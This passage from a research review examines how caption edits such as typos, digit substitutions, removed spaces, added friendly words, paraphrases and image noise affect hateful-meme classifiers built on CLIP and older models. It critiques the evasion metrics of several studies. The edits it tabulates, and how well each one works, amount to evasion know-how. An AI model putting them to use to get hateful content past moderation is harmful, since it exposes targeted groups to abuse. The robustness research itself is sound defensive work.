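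Evtimov and colleagues edited only the transcript, inserting emojis, decorative characters and typos, or splitting words. The same edits may have less effect in an uploaded picture. A decorative "s" has a different character code from an ordinary one, so it changes the string. But when it is drawn in a picture, OCR may well output an ordinary "s", so the edit would not reach the text encoder. If a character looks identical to a Latin letter, the redrawn picture would be the same as the original.

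Degraded lettering exists only in the picture, so a test that uses only the transcript misses it. Aggarwal and colleagues blurred the lettering or covered it with white and black specks before they ran OCR.

Processing after OCR can also change the outcome. If OCR correctly reads "$mell" in a caption, deleting special characters, as Shah and colleagues did for PrideMM, turns the word into "mell", which is no closer to "smell". Replacing "$" with "s" would recover the word but damage captions that mention a price.

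### How the tokenizer splits a misspelled word

Before CLIP's text encoder processes the transcript, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces from a fixed list. According to Radford and colleagues, the list has 49,152 entries, and the tokenizer converts the text to lower case and uses byte-pair encoding. This method starts from single characters and joins pairs that often occurred next to each other in the text used to build the list. As a result, common words become single pieces and rare strings stay split into several.

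A toy tokenizer with four joining rules shows what a typo does. In order, the rules join "s" and "m" into "sm", "e" and "l" into "el", "el" and "l" into "ell", and "sm" and "ell" into "smell".

| Step | smell | smlel |
|---|---|---|
| start | s, m, e, l, l | s, m, l, e, l |
| join s and m | sm, e, l, l | sm, l, e, l |
| join e and l | sm, el, l | sm, l, el |
| join el and l | sm, ell | sm, l, el |
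| join sm and ell | smell | sm, l, el |

The correct word "smell" is one piece, but the misspelled "smlel" is split into three, "sm", "l" and "el". CLIP's real list of pieces would probably split "smlel" differently, but the principle is the same. Each piece has its own set of numbers, learned in training, and these three pieces appear in many unrelated words.

A typo need not split the text into many more pieces. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) tested 110 pairs of short prompts in which one version had a single character replaced or two letters swapped, such as "capitla" for "capital". The misspelled prompts had 1.08 times as many pieces on average. This was measured with the tokenizer of GPT-2, a language model, and most words in the prompts were unchanged. A typo therefore mainly replaces the piece that stood for the word, rather than adding many new ones.

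The pieces then pass through the layers of the encoder, where they influence one another. Radford and colleagues take the transcript's embedding from the output at the marker that ends the text, so any changed piece can affect the whole embedding. The surrounding words can also help the encoder interpret an altered word, as "Love the way you … today" limits what the missing word could be. Familiar informal spellings such as "luv" probably appeared often enough in CLIP's web data for it to learn what they mean, but unusual misspellings did not.

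The tokenizer converts all text to lower case, so "LOVE" and "love" in the transcript become the same tokens. Capitals still look different in the picture, so changing the case can change the image embedding.

Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, measured how editing a search query changes the results of CLIP-style models. They used each model to rank about a million video frames by their similarity to each of 190 queries written for a video-retrieval competition, then edited the queries and compared the rankings. Typos and changes in punctuation altered the rankings least, although even a full stop at the end of a query had some effect. Synonyms, paraphrases and cutting the query down to its keywords altered them a great deal. Shuffling the words mattered less than dropping some of them, which suggests that the encoders rely more on which words are present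 than on their order.

Tran and Rossetto also divided the change in ranking by the distance the embedding moved. Trivial edits had the largest effect relative to that distance. A full stop barely moved the embedding but rearranged the results more than the distance would suggest, while a paraphrase moved it a long way and changed the results accordingly.

These findings apply only loosely to meme classifiers. A ranking of a million frames contains many near-ties, so a tiny shift can reorder it, while a classifier changes its answer only if the score crosses a threshold. Tran and Rossetto also tested seven models, none of which was OpenAI's original CLIP. Still, their results suggest that a paraphrase, the edit that looks most natural to a reader, may move a transcript's embedding further than a typo does.

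Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested a classification task, which is closer to moderation. They used CLIP's text encoder to sort news texts by topic, without training it for the task, and searched for the single-character change that would most disrupt the classification of each text. Accuracy fell from 74.4% to 44.7% for a CLIP model of the size Hate-CLIPper uses. For two larger models, it fell from 71.1% to 37.6% and from 67.3% to 35.8%. In this test they did allow edits that create new words, but altering one letter will rarely change the topic of a news text, so changed meaning probably explains little of the drop. These are worst-case figures, and an ordinary typo would do less harm.

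In a second experiment, unlike the first, edits could not turn one English word into another. CLIP had to find the image that matched a description. It ranked the correct image first for 49.1% of the unedited descriptions, 37.3% after one adversarial character change and 30.7% after two. The text encoder is therefore sensitive to spelling even when the edits create no new words. Neither experiment involved memes, and a meme classifier also uses the image.

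### OCR errors without an adversary

Ordinary OCR errors lowered other models' scores as well as BERT's. Kirk and colleagues trained several models on the challenge's memes, then tested them on challenge memes with the supplied transcripts, the same memes with OCR transcripts, and Pinterest memes with OCR transcripts. The table gives F1 scores for detecting hate.

| Model | Challenge memes, supplied transcript | Challenge memes, OCR | Pinterest memes, OCR |
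|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (transcript only) | 0.408 | 0.320 | 0.327 |
| Concat BERT (joins text and image features) | 0.321 | 0.278 | 0.184 |
| MMBT-Grid (one transformer for text and image) | 0.396 | 0.328 | 0.351 |
| Late fusion (combines a text model and an image model) | 0.499 | 0.471 | 0.377 |
| Linear probe on CLIP's image features | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.569 |

The first two columns isolate the effect of OCR, because only the transcript differs. BERT lost 22% of its score, and late fusion lost 6%. The three models that also received the picture each lost a smaller share than BERT, which would fit with the picture partly compensating for garbled words. The sample had only 540 memes, so the smaller differences may be partly due to chance.

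The Pinterest column mixes several causes, so the fall in late fusion from 0.471 to 0.377 can't be put down to OCR alone. Kirk and colleagues found those memes with search terms and used the terms as labels, so some labels are wrong. They hand-checked 50 memes labeled hateful, and only 40 were. The memes also looked different from the challenge's, which all have white lettering with a black edge in the same font. About 15% of the Pinterest memes were only text and 7% were screenshots.

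The OCR programs had trouble with the variety. Kirk and colleagues compared OCR transcripts with hand-typed ones for 100 memes from each source, using a similarity measure on which 1 means the same words. The best combination of OCR program and image preparation for the Pinterest memes scored only 0.67, and the same combination scored 0.32 on the challenge's memes, so an OCR system that works well on one style of lettering can fail on another.

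The linear probe doesn't use a transcript, so OCR errors can't affect it, and it scored highest in every column. Its image input would still include any redrawn words, though.

### What the image encoder gets from the caption

*Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) offers a reason why CLIP's image encoder learned to recognise text. In LAION-2B, a public collection of web images paired with text, the paired text often repeats the words visible in the image. A photograph of a shop sign might be paired with the sign's wording. An encoder can match such an image to its text by recognising the letters, without understanding anything else in the picture. In the 5% of pairs that CLIP scored as most similar, visible text was the dominant feature. Models trained on more pairs with repeated wording relied more on visible text and learned less about the rest of the image. OpenAI hasn't published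 CLIP's own training data, but the released CLIP models had the same bias.

CLIP's image encoder connects the shape of a word to its meaning as well as its spelling. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (2022) used only the image encoder to compare an image of the word "playground" with photographs, and photographs of playgrounds matched far better than chance. CLIP could also match images of nonsense strings with the same strings as text, so it must recognise letters to some extent even in unfamiliar words. That might help it with a misspelled caption, but the experiment doesn't test whether the encoder connects "smlel" with smells.

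Reading ability varies between versions of CLIP. *Language Is Not All You Need* (2023) tested three of them on the challenge's validation memes, giving them no transcript and no training for the task. The two smaller ones had AUROCs of 57.6 and 61.7, and the largest, which divides the image into the smallest squares, had 63.3. The same models judged from pictures of film reviews whether the reviews were positive or negative, and got 59.6%, 59.8% and 64.0% right. The pictures contain only words, so the models must have read some of them, but guessing would get about 50% right, so they didn't read well. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP read best on these two datasets, which have computer-drawn lettering.

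Better results come from training a classifier on the image embeddings. In *Mapping Memes to Words for Multimodal Hateful Meme Classification*, Burbi, Baldrati and colleagues (2023) compared CLIP's text and image encoders on the challenge's unseen test set. The transcript alone gave an AUROC of 63.4, the meme image alone gave 81.4, and adding the two embeddings together gave 82.9. On HarMeme, the figures were 87.0, 91.6 and 91.6. They conclude that the image encoder captures the overlaid words as well as the picture. This is plausible, since many memes in the challenge share a picture and differ only in their words, and an encoder that didn't capture the words would give them almost the same embedding. However, Burbi and colleagues didn't test the image encoder on memes without their captions, so their conclusion remains an inference.

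Kumar and Nandakumar came closer to such a test with Hate-CLIPper. They used a text detector to find the lettering in each meme, then either covered it with the average pixel value or filled it in from the surrounding picture (inpainting), and trained the classifier on the altered images. They report, without giving numbers, that this and the other variations they tried performed the same or slightly worse.

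Hate-CLIPper still received the correct transcript in this experiment, so the result suggests only that the lettering in the picture adds little when the model also gets the words as clean text. The image encoder may still use the lettering. Kumar and Nandakumar call the procedure data augmentation and don't explain whether they removed the captions from the test memes or only from the training memes. If they altered only the training memes, the experiment is even weaker evidence about whether the encoder uses the lettering. A test of whether the pixels can make up for a bad transcript would have to damage the transcript and compare memes with and without their lettering.

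The image encoder also receives a much smaller picture than OCR can use. Kumar and Nandakumar's version of CLIP takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and divides it into squares of 14 by 14. If a meme is 800 pixels wide and its letters are 40 pixels tall, the letters shrink to about 11 pixels, less than the height of one square. A slight change to a letter may therefore be lost from the image embedding while OCR on the full-size meme still picks it up.

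### How the change reaches the score

For a classifier that multiplies the embeddings, simple algebra shows how these changes combine. Let v be the image embedding and t the transcript embedding, both after any trained projections. A linear classifier on their products gives the score

s = v·Wt + b

where W is a grid of weights and b is a constant. The weight in row i and column j multiplies the product of the i-th number in v and the j-th number in t. Cross-fusion uses the whole grid, while align-fusion uses only its diagonal, where i and j are the same.

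Now suppose that an edit changes the transcript embedding by δt and the image embedding by δv. The new score is

s′ = (v + δv)·W(t + δt) + b

Multiplying out the brackets and subtracting the old score gives the change:

s′ − s = v·Wδt + δv·Wt + δv·Wδt

The term v·Wδt is the effect of the new transcript with the old image, and δv·Wt is the effect of the new image with the old transcript. The last term, δv·Wδt, can be nonzero only when both embeddings change. In a transcript-only edit, δv is zero and only v·Wδt remains. Because this term contains v, the effect of the edit still depends on the image.

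An invented example with three numbers per embedding makes this concrete. It uses align-fusion, with weights (3, 1, −2) on the diagonal and b = −1.5, and flags a meme if the score is above zero. The original meme has v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and t = (0.8, 0.6, 0), so

s = 3 × 0.48 + 1 × 0.48 − 2 × 0 − 1.5 = 0.42

and the classifier flags it. Then someone misspells a word in the transcript, which moves t to (0.5, 0.6, 0.62). The score becomes

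s′ = 3 × 0.30 + 1 × 0.48 − 2 × 0 − 1.5 = −0.12

and the classifier lets the meme through, although its picture hasn't changed at all.

If the misspelled word also appears in the picture, the image embedding may move too, for example to (0.5, 0.85, 0.16). The score then falls to about −0.44. The three terms account for the change as follows.

| Term | Calculation | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| v·Wδt (new transcript, old image) | 3 × 0.6 × (−0.3) | −0.54 |
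| δv·Wt (new image, old transcript) | 3 × (−0.1) × 0.8 + 1 × 0.05 × 0.6 | −0.21 |
| δv·Wδt (both changes together) | 3 × (−0.1) × (−0.3) − 2 × 0.16 × 0.62 | −0.11 |
| Total | | −0.86 |

If the OCR software had corrected the spelling, only the image embedding would have changed. The score would have been 0.42 − 0.21 = 0.21, and the classifier would still have flagged the meme. In this example the redrawn edit lowers the score more than the transcript-only edit, but with other numbers the change in the image could raise the score and partly undo the effect of the transcript.

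The same transcript edit has different effects over other pictures:

| Image embedding | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.42 | −0.12 | −0.54 |
| (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.78 | 0.06 | −0.72 |
| (0, 1, 0) | −0.90 | −0.90 | 0 |
| (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | −2.46 | −1.92 | +0.54 |

The picture in the second row makes the edit lower the score more, but the classifier still flags that meme because its score started higher. The edit has no effect in the third row and raises the score in the last row.

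The effect of an edit also depends on which numbers in the embedding change. In the example, the third number of t changes most, from 0 to 0.62, but this has no effect on the score because the third number of v is 0. Only the fall in the first number, from 0.8 to 0.5, changes the score. For this picture, the classifier in effect weights the transcript's numbers by (1.8, 0.8, 0), the products of the numbers in v and the classifier's weights. This vector has a length of about 1.97, so with the picture unchanged, a transcript embedding would have to move by at least 0.42 / 1.97, or about 0.21, before the score could fall to zero. A smaller edit can push a hateful meme below the threshold if it scores only just above it.

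The formula has no term that distinguishes a misspelling from a change of meaning. If "smlel" and "spell" changed the transcript embedding in the same way, no choice of weights could make the classifier flag one caption and pass the other, unless the image embeddings differed. A classifier built on a frozen text encoder can therefore distinguish evasion from changed meaning only as well as CLIP's embeddings do.

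Real classifiers don't follow the formula exactly. Hate-CLIPper's best version passes the products through three hidden layers, which replace negative values with zero. If a small edit leaves the same values negative, the network behaves like the linear formula, with weights that depend on the meme. A larger edit can make some negative values positive or some positive values negative, and the score may then change by much more or much less than the formula predicts. MemeCLIP's cosine classifier also divides by the length of the fused list, which an edit can change. The three terms identify the sources of a change in the score, but only a test on edited memes can show how often the change is large enough to matter.

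## How often did caption edits fool meme classifiers not built on CLIP?

The first experiments with edited memes used now-outdated classifiers such as VisualBERT. These classifiers' scores are a poor guide to how a CLIP-based classifier would perform. The experiments still matter because later researchers adopted their types of edit and their methods of counting failures, and some of those counting methods can hide evasion.

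### Why accuracy can hide evasion

Suppose a platform tests a classifier on 500 hateful and 500 harmless memes, and the classifier gets 400 of each right. Then someone edits all the captions without changing what they mean. The classifier now misses 60 hateful memes it caught before but catches 20 it used to miss. It also stops flagging 40 harmless memes.

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
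| Hateful memes flagged | 400 of 500 | 360 of 500 |
| Harmless memes passed | 400 of 500 | 440 of 500 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Macro-F1 | 80.0 | 79.9 |

After the edit, accuracy is the same and macro-F1 hardly changes, but the classifier misses 60 hateful memes that it caught before. The evasion rate is 15%, or 60 of the 400 hateful memes it originally caught. The flip rate is 7.5%, or 60 of all 800 memes it originally classified correctly.

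Here the flip rate is half the evasion rate because the edits caused no new errors on harmless memes. The flip rate can also be higher than the evasion rate. If an edit made the classifier flag 100 harmless memes that it used to pass, and changed nothing else, the flip rate would be 12.5% and the evasion rate zero.

The 20 hateful memes that the classifier newly caught can fairly be ignored, because people who want to post hate can choose whether to edit. Someone whose meme already gets through has no reason to change it, and neither does the author of a harmless meme. On a real platform, the 60 losses in the example would occur, but most of the gains would not.

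Researchers who study text alone often report a measure similar to the evasion rate. *HateBench* (2025), which tests hate speech detectors on text written by language models, uses an "attack success rate", the share of edited hate speech that a detector classifies as not hateful.

### Edits to plain text

Researchers commonly used small edits to test hate speech detectors before datasets of hateful memes existed. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) tried six kinds of edit on seven text-only detectors, mostly using tweets and Wikipedia comments. They edited only the hateful test items and reported the F1 score for the hateful class, so fewer false alarms couldn't make up for missed hate.

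The table gives results for two of the seven detectors. One relied on short character sequences, and the other was a neural network that processed whole words.

| Edit | Harmless example | Character-based detector | Word-based detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | skunks smell bad | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Typos | sknuks smlel bad | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Digits for letters | skunk5 sm3ll b4d | 0.61 | 0.19 |
| Spaces inside words | sku nks sm ell b ad | 0.75 | 0.42 |
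| No spaces | skunkssmellbad | 0.54 | 0.00 |
| Common words added | skunks smell bad river morning table | 0.48 | 0.27 |

A drop in F1 score understates the damage. Suppose a detector catches 75 of 100 hateful texts and also flags 25 harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.75. If it then catches only 54 hateful texts and the false alarms stay the same, F1 falls by 20%, to 0.60, but the detector catches 28% fewer hateful texts.

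The word-based detectors did so badly because they had a fixed vocabulary and treated every word outside it as the same "unknown" word, so a text without spaces became a single unknown word. BERT and CLIP split unfamiliar strings into smaller pieces, so their performance is much less likely to fall to zero.

The paper's title refers to an edit that removed all the spaces and then added the single word "love" at the end. It reduced the F1 of all five word-based detectors to 0.01 or less. The friendly word did very little of this, though, since removing the spaces had already brought those detectors to 0.01 or less. The two character-based detectors scored 0.54 and 0.56 without spaces, and 0.52 and 0.55 once "love" was added. A long string of harmless words had a larger effect, reducing their scores to between 0.47 and 0.50 without any other change. (Gröndahl and colleagues label the "love"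 scores as macro-F1, but a macro-F1 of 0 would mean that the detector also got every ordinary text wrong, so these are presumably scores for the hateful class too.)

Gröndahl and colleagues argue that adding hateful words to an ordinary text makes it hateful, but adding ordinary words to a hateful text usually doesn't make it harmless. A typical classifier ignores this asymmetry because it weighs all the evidence for both classes together. The additive meme classifiers described earlier have the same problem, since friendly words in the transcript can lower a score that the rest of the caption raised. The argument applies to added words that have nothing to do with the message, because added words sometimes comment on the others. For example, "Skunks smell bad" is no longer an insult to skunks when "said nobody who knows one" is added.

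The researchers didn't ask anyone to read the edited texts. They relied on psychological research showing that people can read words with swapped inner letters or with digits in place of letters, which is reasonable evidence for those two edits. They acknowledge that text without spaces is harder to read, but argue that a reader willing to make an effort can still work out the message.

They also tried the "love" edit on Google's Perspective, a commercial service that scores how toxic a text is, using nine insulting sentences from an earlier study. The scores fell from between 0.88 and 0.99 to between 0.15 and 0.37. The hand-made typos from that study had a much smaller effect than it had reported a year before, probably because Google had updated the service in between. Any measured evasion rate therefore applies to the version of the detector that was tested.

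The basic weakness persists in newer detectors. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, repeated the *HateBench* experiments, including the adversarial edits. They conclude that the original study slightly overestimated the problem but its overall findings still hold. OpenAI's newer moderation model resisted the edits only slightly better than the older one.

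### Edits to the transcript alone

Caption edits may work less well on memes than on plain text, because a meme classifier can also use the image. Evtimov and colleagues, most of them at Facebook AI, tested this on six classifiers trained on the Hateful Memes Challenge. One averaged the text and image features (late fusion), one concatenated them (mid fusion), and four fed both into a single transformer (early fusion). Three of the six divided the image into a grid and trained the part of the network that processes it along with the rest, while the other three used a public object detector without changing it.

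All six classifiers were weak even on unedited memes. Their accuracy on the balanced test set was between 58.8% and 63.2%, while the best VisualBERT model in the original challenge paper had reached 69.5%. This affects how to read the flip rates, because many of the correct answers must have been close calls. In a simplified example, a classifier that reliably labeled 200 of 1,000 memes and guessed the rest would get about 600 right, but almost any disturbance could undo the 400 lucky guesses.

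Evtimov and colleagues compared five attackers with different knowledge of the system. Earlier research had mostly assumed that an attacker either knows everything about a model or can only observe its answers. In practice, an attacker might have the public training data or know which public object detector the classifier uses. The table gives the flip rates.

| What the attacker has | Edits to the picture only | Edits to the transcript only |
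|---|---|---|
| The classifier itself | 98% (grid models), at least 24% (object detector models) | 25–30% |
| The training data | 44% | 16–19% |
| The object detector | 45% | – |
| Technical skill but no access | 12–17% | – |
| Neither skill nor access | 5–8% (random noise) | 9–15% (light random edits) |

The light random edits to the transcript and the edits guided by the training data had the same maximum edit distance, so the rise from 9–15% with random edits to 16–19% with guided ones comes from choosing better edits rather than making more.

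The paper's abstract reports that image attacks caused errors in 45% of cases and text attacks in 30%, but these figures assume attackers with different knowledge. The 30% is the top of the range for attackers who have the classifier itself or scramble the text completely, while image attackers reached 45% with only the public object detector. When both have the training data, the gap is wider, at 44% for image attacks and 16–19% for text attacks. For people with no expertise, however, editing the transcript flipped more memes than adding random noise to the picture. They are probably the most common evaders on real platforms, although they could also alter the picture in other ways.

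The heaviest random edits, which left no readable message, also flipped 25–30% of the memes. The classifiers therefore kept at least 70% of their correct answers with a meaningless transcript, so many of those answers must have come from the picture or from a general tendency towards one label. Evtimov and colleagues argue that the lighter edits keep the message understandable because the edit distance is limited, but they report no test in which people read the edited memes.

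They also don't report hateful and harmless memes separately, so nobody can calculate the evasion rate from their figures. Hateful memes make up half of the test set but less than 40% of the whole dataset, so a classifier may have learned to call too many memes harmless. Suppose it classifies 600 test memes correctly, of which only 200 are hateful, and an edit flips 90 of them, or 15%. The evasion rate is 45% if all 90 are hateful and zero if all 90 are harmless.

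The type of fusion made little difference when an attacker edited only the picture or only the transcript. When an attacker with the training data edited both, the flip rate reached 73% for the classifier that concatenates features and 67% for the grid version of MMBT, one of the transformers. Neither had stood out when only one input changed, so the two changes may reinforce each other, as the last term of the formula for product-based classifiers allows. But these two classifiers fuse their inputs differently, so the result doesn't point to a particular kind of fusion as the cause.

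*Understanding and Measuring Robustness of Multimodal Learning* (Vishwamitra, Hu and colleagues, 2021) tested a late-fusion classifier and MMBT on 250 memes from the challenge and got a very different result for text.

| What they changed | Late fusion | MMBT |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the transcript, replaced with others | 0% | 0% |
| The picture, slightly altered almost everywhere | 59% | 47% |
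| Both of the above | 59% | 47% |
| Selected parts of the picture, the transcript or both, removed | 97% | 83% |

Replacing words never worked, which is surprising. Evtimov and colleagues changed the classification of 9–15% of memes with light random edits on the same kinds of classifier, and one would expect even a careless paraphrase to change a few borderline decisions. The search for replacement words may have failed, or its limits may have been too tight. In one of Vishwamitra and colleagues' own examples, removing words fooled the classifier without any change to the image. The 0% success rate is therefore weak evidence that meme classifiers can withstand paraphrasing.

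The 97% and 83% aren't evasion rates either, because removing a word can remove the insult, and Vishwamitra and colleagues report no check on whether the hateful meaning survived. The 100% success rate in their abstract, reached after removing 1.16% of the input, was measured on a system that answers questions about photographs.

### Edits drawn into the picture

People who post memes can't edit the transcript, so Aggarwal and colleagues tested changes to the image file. In *HateProof*, they altered each test meme, ran Google's commercial OCR service on the altered image, and gave the classifier that image and the new transcript.

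They used VisualBERT, a similar transformer called UNITER, and a third classifier that concatenates features from a text model, RoBERTa, and an image model, ResNet. The datasets were the challenge's memes, HarMeme, and MAMI, a collection of memes about women, each labeled misogynistic or not. The edits were not tuned to any particular classifier. They produced nine altered versions of each test set, and the table shows how much macro-F1 fell for seven of them. Each range covers the three classifiers, and a minus sign means the score rose.

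| Change to the meme | Challenge memes | MAMI | HarMeme |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (macro-F1) | 60.9 to 63.5 | 85.0 to 85.5 | 73.7 to 78.5 |
| One tiny added word | −0.6 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.5 | −2.9 to −0.2 |
| Blurred lettering | −1.4 to 0.7 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 5.1 to 10.0 |
| Specks on the lettering | −1.6 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 1.2 | −2.8 to 3.9 |
| Many specks over the whole picture | 2.0 to 3.9 | 4.4 to 5.5 | 8.3 to 16.6 |
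| Newspaper-style dots over the whole picture | 0.5 to 3.8 | 6.8 to 14.5 | 4.6 to 7.9 |
| Strongly scattered pixels over the whole picture | 2.7 to 6.7 | 4.2 to 8.8 | 25.4 to 28.2 |
| Added word and specks over the whole picture | 1.4 to 3.2 | 5.3 to 16.5 | 5.0 to 6.6 |

The abstract gives the largest drop as 10%, but the paper's results include drops of up to 28.2. The 10% may refer to the blurred lettering, or to UNITER's average drop on HarMeme across all nine changes, which is 9.94. Aggarwal and colleagues call the drops percentages, but their tables are much more consistent if the figures are percentage points, in which case blurring the lettering took UNITER from 78.5 to about 68.5.

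On that reading, scattering the pixels reduced the classifiers to nearly chance performance on HarMeme. VisualBERT's macro-F1 fell from 75.6 to about 47, and because about 26% of HarMeme's memes are hateful, labeling them by coin toss would also score about 47. Aggarwal and colleagues observe that the classifiers lost the least on the challenge's memes, but part of the reason is that they started at only 61 to 64 there, where a coin toss would score 50. VisualBERT's loss of 6.7 points on those memes was more than half of its lead over chance.

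Aggarwal and colleagues added the word "LOVE" in very small letters at a random place in the picture. They took the idea from Gröndahl and colleagues but left the spaces between words in place, although removing them had caused most of the damage in the text experiments. That may explain why the added word hardly mattered. A simpler possible reason is that OCR missed such small letters, in which case the transcript stayed the same and the experiment didn't test added words at all. *HateProof* doesn't give the OCR output. It reports the same results for "CARESS", which would fit either explanation.

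The apparent improvement on HarMeme is probably noise. The test set has only 354 memes, about 93 of them hateful. For a classifier as good as UNITER, missing three more hateful memes would lower macro-F1 by a little over one point, so a change of one or two points in either direction means little. Aggarwal and colleagues suggest instead that the training data may already have contained memes like some of the altered ones.

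Blurring the lettering did the most harm of any caption edit, but only on HarMeme. OCR may have failed more often there, perhaps because HarMeme consists of real posts with varied lettering, while the challenge's memes all have the same large white letters. Without OCR error rates, this is a guess. Breiteneder, Masoudian and Belal (2026) later found, in *Robust Harmful Meme Detection under Missing Modalities via Shared Representation Learning*, that existing harmful meme detectors perform worse when the text is missing, as can happen when OCR works badly.

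Changes to the whole picture usually hurt the classifiers more than changes to the lettering. But the specks and scattered pixels also covered the caption, which OCR then had to read, so the results don't separate the effect of the damaged picture from that of the damaged letters. Combining edits had no consistent effect. On MAMI, the RoBERTa and ResNet classifier lost 0.1 points from the added word alone, 5 to 6 from the specks alone, and 16.5 from both together. The other two classifiers lost only 5.3 and 6.4 points from the combination.

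Aggarwal and colleagues say their changes preserve the message, but they report no test of this with readers. The assumption is most likely to hold for the tiny added word and least likely for strongly scattered pixels.

The paper also tests defences, with mixed success. *Fall into a Pit, Gain in a Wit* (2025) still uses one of the earlier paper's edits, the heavy version of the specks, to test a harmful meme detector built on a newer vision-language model. That test alters the whole picture, so a good score on it is little evidence that a detector can handle misspelled or reworded captions.

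### Why the results can't be ranked

The experiments differ in what the researchers changed, in whether the changes passed through OCR, and in how they counted the errors.

| Study | What changed | OCR run again? | Memes or texts edited | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gröndahl and colleagues | plain text, no picture | not applicable | hateful only | F1 for the hateful class |
| Evtimov and colleagues | transcript, picture or both | no | hateful and harmless | flip rate |
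| Vishwamitra and colleagues | transcript, picture or both | no | 250 challenge memes | attack success rate |
| Aggarwal and colleagues | lettering or whole picture in the image file | yes | hateful and harmless | drop in macro-F1 |

On the challenge's memes, light random edits to the transcript flipped 9–15% of correct answers, while Aggarwal and colleagues' changes to the lettering moved macro-F1 by less than two points. This gap doesn't show that redrawn edits are much weaker than transcript-only edits, because the two measures could differ this much for the same behaviour. For example, suppose a classifier gets 600 of 1,000 memes right, and an edit reverses 12% of its right answers and 12% of its wrong ones. It loses 72 correct answers and gains 48, so the flip rate is 12% but accuracy falls by only 2.4 points, from 60% to 57.6%.

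The flip rate and the loss of accuracy differ mainly when edits are random. Someone who uses a model to choose edits that cause errors will accidentally correct few predictions, so the two figures should be closer.

A platform would most want to know how many of the hateful memes it now catches would get through with a redrawn caption, after OCR had processed the new version and readers had confirmed that the meaning was the same. None of these four studies measured that. Aggarwal and colleagues edited memes in the way closest to this, but a drop in macro-F1 can't be converted into an evasion rate without the classifier's predictions for each meme before and after the edit.

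## How well do CLIP-based classifiers withstand edited captions?

In *Rainbow Noise*, Tong, Wei and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test so far of a CLIP-based meme classifier on edited captions. They changed the transcripts of real memes but left the original captions in the images, and MemeCLIP's accuracy fell from 74.3% to 70.8% at worst. That is a small loss, but editing the caption in a real post would also change the image, which might make the loss larger or smaller.

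### The Rainbow Noise benchmark

The benchmark uses PrideMM, the collection of real posts that Shah and colleagues built along with MemeCLIP. Tong and colleagues report a split of 3,136 memes for training, 924 for validation and 1,003 for testing. They trained the classifiers only on unedited memes.

They compared MemeCLIP with MemeBLIP2 and GPT-4.1, a general-purpose OpenAI model that accepts images. MemeBLIP2 (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) copies MemeCLIP's projections, adapters and position-by-position multiplication but takes its embeddings from BLIP-2, another pretrained image-and-text model. Ran Tong and Jiaqi Liu worked on both the MemeBLIP2 paper and the benchmark, so the benchmark is partly a test of their own system.

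The benchmark has four kinds of transcript edit, shown here on the skunk caption.

| Edit | Harmless example |
|---|---|
| Typos | lvoe the way you smlel tdoay |
| Targeted character edits, chosen to increase the classifier's error | love the wq7 you s%eXl today |
| Trigger phrases, short fixed strings added to every caption | vop zan kii love the way you smell today |
| Paraphrase by back-translation into another language and back | I love how you smell today |

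The edits are heavier than these examples suggest. The typos alter 14 of the 28 words in the paper's sample caption, a supportive message. The targeted edits are supposed to be small, but in the sample they turn "human" and "freedom" into random strings and insert the phrase "universal gas constant". Nobody could recover the message from that transcript, so some of the measured effect of targeted edits comes from destroying the caption, which isn't evasion. The sample also contains symbols such as "%" and "#", which the cleaning step that Shah and colleagues applied to PrideMM's transcripts would have deleted.

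Tong and colleagues also damaged the pictures in three ways: with a single faint pattern designed to confuse many image models, with a standard set of 15 distortions such as blur and noise, and with random mixtures of simple image changes. They tested each transcript edit alone, each kind of picture damage alone, and all twelve combinations.

### Accuracy with edited transcripts

| Transcript | MemeCLIP | MemeBLIP2 | GPT-4.1 |
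|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 74.3% | 76.8% | 73.8% |
| Typos | 72.1% | 72.4% | 72.0% |
| Targeted character edits | 70.8% | 72.4% | 74.8% |
| Trigger phrases | 72.5% | 74.1% | 73.6% |
| Back-translation | 74.3% | 71.9% | 73.2% |

Spelling changes lowered MemeCLIP's accuracy somewhat, but paraphrases did not. This is a little surprising, because Tran and Rossetto found that paraphrases disturbed the search results of CLIP-style models much more than typos did. The paraphrases may have had no effect here partly because they were mild. In the sample caption, "unsure" became "not sure" and "nonetheless" became "nevertheless". An embedding can also change a lot in ways that don't affect the classifier's output. MemeBLIP2, however, did worst on the paraphrases.

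About half of PrideMM is hateful, so guessing would be about 50% accurate. MemeCLIP's accuracy was about 24 points higher, and the targeted edits lowered it by 3.5 points, or about a seventh of that margin.

GPT-4.1 gained one point from the targeted edits. Tong and colleagues suggest that the edits improved the model's reasoning by breaking up a misleading language pattern, but a one-point gain is too small to need such an explanation. GPT-4.1 could presumably also read the unedited caption in the image, which may be why none of the transcript edits affected it much.

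### The pictures kept the original words

All four are transcript-only edits, so in the formula for product-based classifiers both terms that involve a changed image are zero.

A misspelling redrawn in the image would have less effect than in the benchmark if the OCR software corrected it. If the software passed it on, the changed image could add to the loss in performance or partly offset it. The benchmark doesn't show which outcome is more common, because Tong and colleagues didn't redraw any captions or run OCR on the damaged pictures.

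The paper's introduction lists look-alike symbols as a common disguise, but none of the four edits focuses on them. However, OCR might undo such a disguise in a redrawn caption.

The tests with damaged pictures have the opposite limitation. The distortion covered the whole meme, including the lettering, but the classifiers still received a perfect transcript, whereas a platform's OCR would have had to read the damaged letters. MemeCLIP's accuracy was 74.4% on clean pictures, 75.3% with the faint pattern, 72.4% with the standard distortions and 74.3% with the mixtures.

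### How much of the loss could be chance?

An accuracy near 74% on 1,003 memes has a 95% margin of error of about 2.7 points. The losses from typos (2.2 points) and trigger phrases (1.8 points) are smaller than that, and the loss from targeted edits is only slightly larger.

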